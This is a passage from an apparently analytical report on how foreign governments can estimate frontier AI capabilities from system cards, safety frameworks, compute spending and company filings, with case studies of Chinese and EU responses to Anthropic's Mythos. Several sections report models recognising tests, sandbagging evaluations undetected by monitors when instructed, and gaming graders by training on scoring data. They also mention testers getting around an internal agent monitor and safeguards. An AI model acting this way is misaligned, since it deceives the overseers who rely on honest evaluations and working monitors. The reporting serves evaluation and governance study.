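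Outside readers have criticized this kind of evidence as thin. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's weapons decision on Mythos 5.1 points out that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The latest card reports larger trials, but their results are also hard to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes graders' estimates that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also reported significant trouble with the software around the model, which may explain some of the reports' weakness.

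Google is franker than most developers about the uncertainty in predicting real-world harm from test results. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical or empirical data. A foreign ministry trying to make the same estimates has even less data to work with.

### Automation of AI research

A government that fears falling permanently behind should care most about whether a model speeds up development of the next one. Anthropic sets its threshold at a model that can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. The company judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

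Anthropic could no longer judge the model's ability to do research and engineering from automated tests, since recent models pass all but one of them. It relied mainly on its experience of using the model. In a survey of eighteen staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. The company also published several embarrassing failures, including one in which the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a better measurement by chance.

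From other figures in the card, an analyst can work out one that Anthropic does not print. Technical staff thought that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic replies that individual productivity carries over only weakly to research progress, partly because ideas need computing power for testing, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Suppose that the pace of progress *m* rises as a fixed power *k* of productivity *u*:

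*m* = *u*^*k*

If a gain of 40 doubles the pace, *k* is about 0.19, and a gain of 4 then gives *m* ≈ 1.3. On these assumptions, Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's progress by around 30%. This estimate is rough, because staff estimated their own productivity and the fixed power is a simplification, but a ministry can track it. According to Mowshowitz, METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times in November, and possibly as high as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, which Mowshowitz disputes.

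The card also contains a lead that a rival laboratory might value more than all the test scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and with Mythos Preview the index began to climb between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steeply as before, depending on where one places the break in the trend. The company attributes this to specific advances by human researchers. It gave outside reviewers more detail but left the advances out of the card because they are sensitive. Foreign readers therefore know that an American company found something that worked, but they have to guess what it was.

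### Who else tested the model

A result from an outside tester deserves more weight than one from the developer, though the developer still decides what to publish. Anthropic says METR and the research group Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before release, and that unnamed government organizations examined cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In one outside test, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to get that far. They also warned that the task was unusually well suited to AI because it was so easy to check.

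The names also give an intelligence service a short list of people and organizations that know more than the card contains and are worth approaching. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 card includes a section on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, so an allied government has examined the model itself. Redactions can help identify such people too. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that its technical staff can see the redacted text, that some external reviewers will too, and that it asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

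### What the cards leave out

No card includes a model's weights, and the training sections would not help anyone build a copy. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. OpenAI covers Astra's data and training in three short paragraphs, one of them about how to compare test scores. Anthropic also withheld the parameter count and architecture of its June models, as *Behold Mythos!*, a review published by deeplearning.ai, points out. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section of the Mythos 5.2 card.

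System cards rarely reveal engineering details by accident either. One of the failures Anthropic published came from a session about adapting chip optimizations from one type of processor to another. The table shows that the model got the facts wrong, but Anthropic removed the facts themselves.

Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its dangerous-capability tests in separate safety reports, so an analyst who reads only the model card gets a summary. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes its purpose as providing "essential information". Anthropic, a rival, compares the newer Gemini 4 Carbon with Fable 5.2 on its product page. The Google model scores higher on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, but lower on three tests of coding and science. The cells for cybersecurity and protein design are blank, and an analyst should treat those results as unknown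 rather than as signs of weakness or concealment.

Companies now write more about their models' behavior. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available, and the card came with a new chapter of staff impressions, a separate risk report and a technical blog post. But capability has not become easier to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that its judgments increasingly rest on subjective impressions, because many of the tests with clear scores are now too easy for the model.

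### Why a low score proves little

How much effort testers put into getting good work out of a model can change what they conclude about it. On a task that involved speeding up code, Anthropic recorded a 190-fold improvement for Opus 4.6 with its standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and a 427-fold improvement with an experimental one. Anthropic treats 300-fold as equivalent to forty hours of expert work, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model reached that threshold. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle, and reran the tests for Opus 4.6. It ran its in-house cyber tests of Mythos Preview without extended thinking and at the default level of effort, although it gave the model a tool for reasoning between steps.

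A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card covers this problem, including cases where the model shows awareness of a test internally without mentioning it. The card also examines whether the model might deliberately do badly on dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on evaluations, could do so without its monitors detecting it, though OpenAI does not report that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. A foreign reader can therefore no longer treat a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability, even when the company reports the score honestly.

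High scores can also mislead. In two of its research tests, Mythos Preview found ways to cheat that Anthropic had not seen there before. In one, it trained a forecasting model on the data the grader used to score it. Anthropic removed the affected trials and had people check the top scores. An analyst should look for a report of such checks before accepting a record result.

Companies also choose which results to include. Anthropic left out biology tests that an earlier model had saturated, and dropped two others, one because of doubts about its design. It chose its examples of the model's research failures partly because they were easy to share, and they support its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company believes the examples are representative, and they may well be, but outsiders cannot draw a different sample.

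Applied to the Mythos Preview card, the three labels give statements like these:

| What Anthropic reported | Label | What a foreign ministry can write down |
|---|---|---|
| Staff began using the model on February 24 | Minimum | An American company had it at least six weeks before the card appeared |
| It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network | Minimum | It can break into small, poorly defended networks on its own |
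| It failed on a simulated industrial network | Unknown | Whether it can attack a power grid |
| Experts gave its help with weapons a median grade of 2 out of 4 | Estimate | It would save specialists time on reading and planning |
| Staff felt about four times as productive | Estimate | It sped up Anthropic's research by perhaps 30% |
| No parameter count or training method | Unknown | How large the model is and how to build another |

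A country's minimum capability is the best result that any of its companies has achieved. That result should be reported with the company's name, because there may be no one in the country who has all the companies' models.

### Safety frameworks as evidence

A safety framework shows what a company thinks is coming, though it contains no test results. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks that "may arise" from powerful models, and companies have little reason to write rules for abilities they consider remote. Anthropic sets a threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress and designs it to trigger early in a feedback loop. A ministry can reasonably infer that Anthropic sees this as a serious possibility within the next few generations of models, but the threshold is not evidence that the company has reached it.

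Comparing versions of a company's safety framework helps, since a new or reworded threshold may reflect something the company has seen in its own models. Google has published four versions since May 2024. But reading the wording too literally can mislead. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading of its higher weapons threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" to the groups it describes, simply by making them more productive. The company means something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and expects to revise the text. A foreign reader who took the old wording literally would think a threshold had been secretly crossed, and might then mistake the revision for a cover-up.

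The safeguards that a framework triggers can reveal more than its definitions. OpenAI's framework requires protection for a model as capable as Astra even while the model remains inside the company, and OpenAI paused non-compliant internal work until it met the requirements. This tells a rival that OpenAI accepted some delay to its own projects, which is better evidence of how seriously it took the finding than the word "Critical".

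The security section of a framework can show an analyst the strongest attacker that the company claims to resist. If a company claims to stop criminals but makes no such claim about intelligence services, rival and allied governments both learn that a foreign service might be able to steal the model. System cards are vaguer on this point. Anthropic describes the protections on Mythos Preview, which include measures against theft of the weights, as equal to or stronger than those of ASL-3, a tier in its earlier policy, so the analyst has to consult that policy to learn which attackers the tier covered. OpenAI lists encryption of Astra's saved versions, tighter access and stricter isolation. Neither company specifies in these passages which attackers its measures would stop, so the analyst has to treat how either model would fare against a capable foreign intelligence service as unknown.

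## Estimating computing power and unreleased models from company records

Outside analysts estimate the model sizes and computing power that system cards leave out. More computing power has been one of the most dependable ways to make models more capable, and a foreign ministry can tell from even a rough estimate whether a company works at the scale of the leaders or far below it.

The usual formula multiplies four quantities:

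*C* = *N* × *F* × *u* × *t*

Here *C* is the number of operations in the training run, *N* the number of chips, *F* each chip's peak operations per second, *u* the share of that peak the run achieves, and *t* its length in seconds. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, about the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the chips achieve 35% of their peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, then

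*C* = 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26.

An outsider rarely knows *u* or *t*. With 25% utilization and 60 days, the result falls to 1.3 × 10^26, and with 45% and 120 days it rises to 4.7 × 10^26. The whole range is above California's threshold of 10^26 operations and more than ten times the EU's, so an outsider can tell that the model exceeds both, but not whether it took more computing power to train than a competitor's model at 3 × 10^26.

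A second method multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. It doesn't require guesses about chips and dates, but the leading American laboratories disclose neither number.

### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Where analysts look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Securities filings, chip sales, power permits, satellite images | The same chips may serve customers or run many small experiments |
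| Peak speed | Manufacturers' specifications | Speed depends on the number format, and sites mix several types of chip |
| Share of peak achieved | Technical papers, engineers' experience | Leading laboratories seldom publish it |
| Duration | Data center opening dates, model release dates | Companies seldom announce when a run starts or ends |

Electric power is often the easiest clue to observe from abroad, because a large data center needs permits, a grid connection and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page for investors, lists more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts for Colossus 1, a SpaceX site where Anthropic rents capacity. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt would support roughly 730,000 chips of that kind. Under the middle assumptions above, using the entire site to train one model would take about 6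 × 10^26 operations.

The ratio of power to chips depends on the hardware. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports deals for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs. Both differ from Nvidia's chips in speed and power use, so an analyst who applied the Colossus ratio to those deals could badly miscount the chips.

Suppliers' filings are of limited help. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' accounts only as part of much bigger totals. Anthropic's smaller contract with SpaceX is priced at $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites. That works out to almost $8 per chip-hour if only the chips at Colossus 1 are counted, which is high enough to suggest that the second site provides much of the capacity.

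An analyst can also estimate computing power from a company's spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. These figures are single numbers, so the analyst has to supply a range when converting them into operations. If a chip like the H100 costs between $2 and $4 an hour to rent, $10 billion would rent between 1.1 and 2.3 million of them for a quarter. At 35% utilization, they could perform 3 to 6 × 10^27 operations, and the training run in the example would use between 4% and 9% of that.

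Even a fairly precise spending figure therefore doesn't reveal the size of any one model, because most of the chips might be used to answer customers' questions. Projections are even less certain, because spending grows ninefold in two years if it triples annually and sixteenfold if it quadruples.

Chip sales provide a check on the total. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. Anthropic's spending has grown faster than that, and each dollar buys more operations over time, so its share of the world's new capacity is almost certainly rising. A rival government with limited access to chips can learn this without knowing the size of any model.

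### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so its figures are more trustworthy than those on a launch page. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Epoch AI's figure for computing costs in the third quarter is about 75% higher. Some of that difference may be real growth and some may come from counting infrastructure differently, so an analyst should not treat all of it as one quarter's growth.

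Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments range from $276 billion to $901 billion, largely because writers counted different things. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their capacity. Forlini's total is between $542 billion and $567 billion. She also mentions up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, a plan for the company to lease its own data centers. Her total may leave those two out, since adding them gives around $800 billion, the figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The highest figure, in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026), comes from an amendment of November 10 and covers all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing.

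None of these totals measures the computing power Anthropic has today, so a ministry that treated $900 billion as existing capacity would greatly overestimate it. By June 30 the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, and either party could end the original SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice.

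The most useful figure for a rival is the amount due soonest, which EconoTimes reports as $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is nearly $18 billion a quarter, or about 1.8 times what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in the third quarter. If spending kept quadrupling every year, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion in those twelve months, and signed contracts already cover roughly 70% of that. Anthropic can afford these contracts, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from the company's buildout that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. A rival can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic will have much more computing power by late 2027, unless construction or chip deliveries run late.

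The prospectus also contains some engineering information. Forlini describes software, built over years of heavy investment, that spreads Anthropic's work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A government that can't buy enough Nvidia chips learns that a leading laboratory runs on four families of hardware, but not how to write the software. Anthropic also warns investors that its cloud suppliers may gain insight into its computing needs. An intelligence service can infer that three other companies hold better data than the prospectus contains.

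Financing documents can even narrow down the locations of data centers. Augment describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly for data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Such details do little to reassure a rival and would help one planning sabotage.

### What the figures suggest about speed

Anthropic's prospectus and other publications describe how much of its work the company has handed to its models. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial site, repeated two of the figures: Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had put the share at 80%.

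These numbers are weaker evidence of speed than they seem. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had reported eight times as much production code per person as before 2025. A rise from eight to 45 times the earlier level within one quarter would be extraordinary, and a change in what the company counts probably explains part of it. Code volume is also a weak measure of speed because engineers have less reason to keep code short when a machine writes it.

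Anthropic ran a more informative test, comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

In September, Anthropic began publishing measurements of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people supervised the work and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. The company plans to report these measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), so a foreign analyst will be able to follow the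 trend.

The two points allow a crude projection. Because a share can't exceed 100%, a sensible choice is an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of AI-led to human-led work grows at a constant rate. That ratio rose from about 0.01 to 0.35 in six months. At the same rate, AI would lead half of the work by late October and 90% by about February 2027. Two points are too few to plan around, particularly when the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over, but a rival that fears falling behind may well make the same projection.

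Outside evidence suggests a smaller effect on the overall pace. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, based on a study inside the company between August and October. According to Globaia's summary, the estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. An analyst who tracked only chips and power stations would therefore have missed the acceleration.

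How much of it comes from AI is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes the computing power that trains a model from the power that tests researchers' ideas, and argues that growth in the latter brings AI's share below half. He uses a model in which progress depends on research labor *L*, human or artificial, and on research computing *R*:

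progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *R*^0.45

Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labor and research computing makes it twice as fast. By this formula, a laboratory with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the research computing would progress at 54% of Anthropic's speed. The dispute over how much progress depends on computing matters to foreign governments because a country can copy or steal models more easily than it can acquire data centers.

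The estimate that Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's progress by about 30% also depends on the contested assumption that productivity would have to rise about fortyfold to double the pace. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up researchers' labor fivefold would be enough. In that case, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 80%, although Redwood Research does not assume that the gain was fourfold.

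Anthropic's statements have become bolder. In August, the company did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace of research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November, it considered a drastic acceleration "imminent", as Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put it. Anthropic has commercial reasons to sound both fast and careful, so a rival would do better to plan around METR's factor of two, with a range of 1.3 to 3. At a factor of two, each year a competitor still working at the old pace falls behind by another year's worth of progress at that pace.

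### Models that only the staff can use

The companies covered by these estimates do not disclose all of their best models. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the undisclosed models at top companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. Much of this delay is ordinary engineering, because staff need weeks to make a new model cheaper to run, improve its performance on important tasks and train it to refuse harmful requests. They can use the model for their own research in the meantime.

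The few dated cases fit that estimate loosely. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its system card. The general public got Fable 5, a restricted version of the later Mythos 5, only in June, so the delay for a model of that class was up to three and a half months. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it in December 2024, but the model's existence was public during that time. An analyst should therefore record separate dates for first internal use, announcement, limited access and general release.

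The Next Web reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. On that trend, an unreleased model two months ahead of the best public one handles tasks about 1.4 times as long, and one four months ahead handles tasks twice as long. If the best public model can manage eight hours of skilled work, its unreleased successor might manage between eleven and sixteen. These rough estimates assume smooth progress, but progress is sometimes uneven, as when Anthropic's capability index steepened suddenly with Mythos Preview.

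The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now give some models to selected network defenders before anyone else. It also notes that Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model. Methods that start from public products can't produce even a minimum estimate for such a company.

The US government may also be poorly informed. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government testing of models up to 30 days before a planned release, but it is unclear whether this gives officials access to models that companies keep for internal use. A rival government that correctly judges what the companies have may still overestimate what the US government knows.

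### Government use, weaknesses and methods

Military and intelligence use of AI is much harder to estimate than a commercial release gap. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that the most consequential uses of AI in statecraft are also the least visible. Governments have strategic reasons to hide which tasks, data and models they use, and vendors have contractual reasons not to disclose failures. The open literature also offers little help, since Pozniak and Sania identified only twelve papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy work out of nearly 80,000.

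A state can also get more out of a company's model than the public can. It could remove the safeguards, connect the model to classified data and secret tools, or let it work on one problem for far longer than a paying customer could afford. Each of these would increase what the country can do without appearing in a system card, and California's law excludes lawful federal activity from the risks that companies must assess. An estimate based on company records could also be too high, because secrecy might conceal that a ministry bought an advanced model and never got it working with its old databases.

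Published accounts occasionally reveal security weaknesses, but not the details an attacker would need. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. It also describes how British and American government testers received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways around them. Foreign readers can't tell from these accounts where the weaknesses were or whether the companies have since fixed them all.

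The prospectus only hints at training methods. Mowshowitz reads the hint as a plan for "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails. This reveals the company's strategy and how much the company thinks depends on it, but a competing laboratory would still have to discover the technique itself.

### What researchers want companies to disclose

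Charnock and colleagues propose a standard set of disclosures about models that companies use for "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition includes models that are also on sale, because a model can pose special risks inside the company even when outsiders can use it. The disclosures cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and include scores on tests of research skill, the share of computing power that internal models use, how long models work without human direction, and roughly how many employees have access.

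From this list, Charnock and colleagues pick four items that they think offer large benefits at little cost to the company:

1. which worrying behaviors it monitors and how it plans to respond
2. broadly how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
3. which safety measures protect the internal models
4. what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

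They want reports after every significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. The public would get summaries, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

Charnock and colleagues weigh the risks mainly from the company's side. But the second item, a regular public statement of how far internal models surpass released ones, would also give a rival government a number it now has to guess. That could reassure a government that imagines a two-year lead, or alarm one that had assumed there was none. Charnock and colleagues do see this danger for computing power. They warn that news of a large shift toward internal research could push competitors to speed up, and suggest normalized figures or confidential reports instead.

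Two other proposals would have companies disclose more about their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that auditors verify how companies divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and customers. These audits would supply the breakdown that spending estimates lack, and would let a company prove that it was limiting its AI research. The America First Policy Institute suggests, as one of three options, monthly reports to American agencies on the abilities of undisclosed models and the computing power they use. Those reports would give the American government more information but would not inform other governments.

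Any such report is hard to check from outside, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They cite METR's first assessment across several companies as a partial remedy. For that assessment, METR could test the strongest in-house models of four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This gives some assurance to a foreign government that trusts METR, but one that regards METR as an American institution may get very little.

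### A floor without a ceiling

Public models give a usable lower bound on how capable a country's best model is, and the bound holds unless a company loses or destroys the model. It goes out of date within weeks, so a ministry should attach a date to it. For the leading American companies, a sensible working assumption is that the best internal model is two to four months ahead of the best public one.

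That assumption is an estimate and can't serve as an upper bound. It comes from a handful of cases, all known because the company eventually announced the model. The sample would leave out classified programs and any laboratory that kept a breakthrough secret. Better tools can also raise the performance of a model that outsiders already know about.

Computing power comes closest to setting an upper limit, but only on the size of a training run. Under the worked example's middle assumptions, one chip performs about 2.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a secret run of 10^28 operations would need around 3.7 million chips. At the same power per chip as Colossus, they would draw about 5 gigawatts, which a government could hardly hide from satellites or from the companies that sell chips and electricity. Newer chips or a longer run would lower both numbers. A rival that finds no such site can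 reasonably rule out a run of that size, but it can't rule out a better method that needs a tenth of the computing power.

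## What the United States, China and Europe have learned from each other's companies

A careful analyst can learn a good deal from company records, but a government may read them carelessly, ignore them or trust its spies instead. Officials rarely explain how they know something, so the best available way to tell whether they learned it from companies is to compare what they have said and done with what companies had published by then, and to ask whether they could have found it out some other way. Three episodes have left enough public evidence for this comparison: the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, foreign testing of Chinese models, and the American allegation that Chinese laboratories copy models through distillation.

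### How China responded to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it also named the companies in Project Glasswing, its program for sharing the model for defensive work. Chinese readers went through the material within days. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects translated reactions from that month. Few of the observers loudly doubted Anthropic's account, although Anthropic doesn't officially offer any Claude model in China and none of them could run this one. A popular technology account noted that Anthropic was telling people exactly how strong its strongest model was without letting them use it.

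The most useful interpretation for a government came from China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm. Their argument requires no secret information and starts from two published facts: the list of partners and the kinds of software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Chinese banks, power companies and government offices use much of the same software. The analysts reasoned that the partners would get early warning and fixes, while Chinese vendors would have to find the flaws on their own and stay exposed for longer.

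Chinese officials said little at first. When a reporter asked on May 7 about possible AI talks with Washington, the foreign ministry said it had no information available, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* At the end of the month, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), a commentary in a state-run newspaper, attacked Anthropic over a different publication. That publication, a May 14 policy paper, advised Washington to slow China's AI development and imagined an American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028. The commentary suggests that a company's lobbying can annoy Beijing as much as its test results do.

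*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) treated Anthropic's model itself as a security matter. Li Yan, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued that the model made technological independence a question of fundamental national interests. Li complained mainly about exclusion, because Anthropic had given access to the American and British governments and to companies such as Apple and Google, a group Li called an exclusive club.

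The most senior statement on the record came in September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen, writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that some countries and organizations could quickly find many flaws, link them into a path of attack and complete complex hacking tasks. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen may have secret sources, but the passages Martin quotes contain nothing beyond the two companies' own accounts of what such models can do.

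Anonymous reporting goes further than any of these statements. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) summarizes an August Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic refused China access for ordinary purposes. The officials were reportedly drafting responses, possibly including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones, but planned nothing immediate against Anthropic. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) gave much the same account on the same day. The two articles probably rely on the same sources, so an analyst should count them once.

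TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* relays a second anonymous account, from the New York Times, of a closed meeting in Singapore where a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos. The company refused. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. That is an American judgment, and think-tank researchers do sometimes make requests on their own initiative. If the judgment is right, the Chinese government had learned enough from Anthropic's documents to think the model was worth testing, but not enough to make testing unnecessary.

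Chinese state media have also used company documents to study something other than capability. Officials often use Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). In late August the account demanded that, before any substantive talks, the United States prove its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

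Three weeks later it examined Anthropic's public documents, and InternetUA's *У Китаї заявили про ризики конфіденційності для користувачів ШІ компанії Anthropic* (2026) describes what it found. The account counted 13 revisions of the company's privacy policy since 2023 and cited an Anthropic report about passing technical indicators to American intelligence agencies. It also found that two of the three job advertisements it read for threat analysts favored candidates who spoke Chinese or Russian, had worked in government or military intelligence, and held a top secret clearance. It concluded that Anthropic might give users' data to American intelligence without formal legal process.

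The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because any team that tracks Chinese and Russian hackers would want such recruits. But this is the clearest public case of Chinese state media examining an American AI company's documents in detail, and they were interested in the company's connection to Washington. Patell and Guest worried that a rival might overestimate that connection, and ordinary corporate documents written for customers and job applicants can contribute to that mistake.

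Beijing could have learned of Mythos without the announcement, though probably later and less precisely. Documents leaked through Fortune described a class of model larger than Anthropic's Opus line. About a dozen large companies received the model at the start, and their staff talk to colleagues elsewhere. Anyone who maintains widely used software can see the fixes made to it, and a sudden run of fixes for very old flaws would have attracted attention. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four allies, publicly warned that AI could reshape cyber operations within months. By September, Chen could have written most of his article from Western governments' statements alone. The announcement mattered most in April, when China learned from it in a single day what the model could do, who had made it and who had received it.

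### How the European Commission went from reading to testing

The European Commission, although an ally, started with much the same public material. On May 6 Lucilla Sioli, director of its AI Office, told a committee of the European Parliament that "in our analysis of the model" her staff had seen significant capabilities. But LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the office had held some discussions with Anthropic and had not obtained access. The analysis must have relied on documents, those discussions and other people's tests. Sioli also said that the model's cyber skills had grown because its other abilities had, which Anthropic had already written in a blog post.

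Documents were enough to convince her that the model was a concern, and she expected other models to follow. But the documents did not show which European hospitals or power grids were exposed, and officials disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the same hearing that companies were already fixing flaws with less sophisticated models, and that he expected a few painful years rather than doomsday. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, wanted governments to enforce the cybersecurity laws they already had.

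The Commission meanwhile pressed for access. Anthropic declined to attend a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. The public announcement had come almost four months before those powers took effect, and Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview in Europe, so without the announcement the Commission might have had no formal notice of the model.

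The competitor's publication led OpenAI to offer the Commission access to a new model with similar skills. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission with the offer in May, and the company began contacting member states.

Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The two sides then negotiated its scope for months, interrupted in June by an American export restriction. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 for defensive purposes only. By then Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 200 organizations, including NATO.

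ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, the latest version. Five months after the first announcement, the EU could run a model of this class, but it was one version behind and again depended on Anthropic's system card for the newest. One-time access goes out of date as quickly as a document does. To avoid negotiating from scratch each time, the Commission and ENISA are now drawing up a plan for regular access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

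### What outsiders can see of Chinese models

Chinese companies release many AI models but publish safety results for few of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun.

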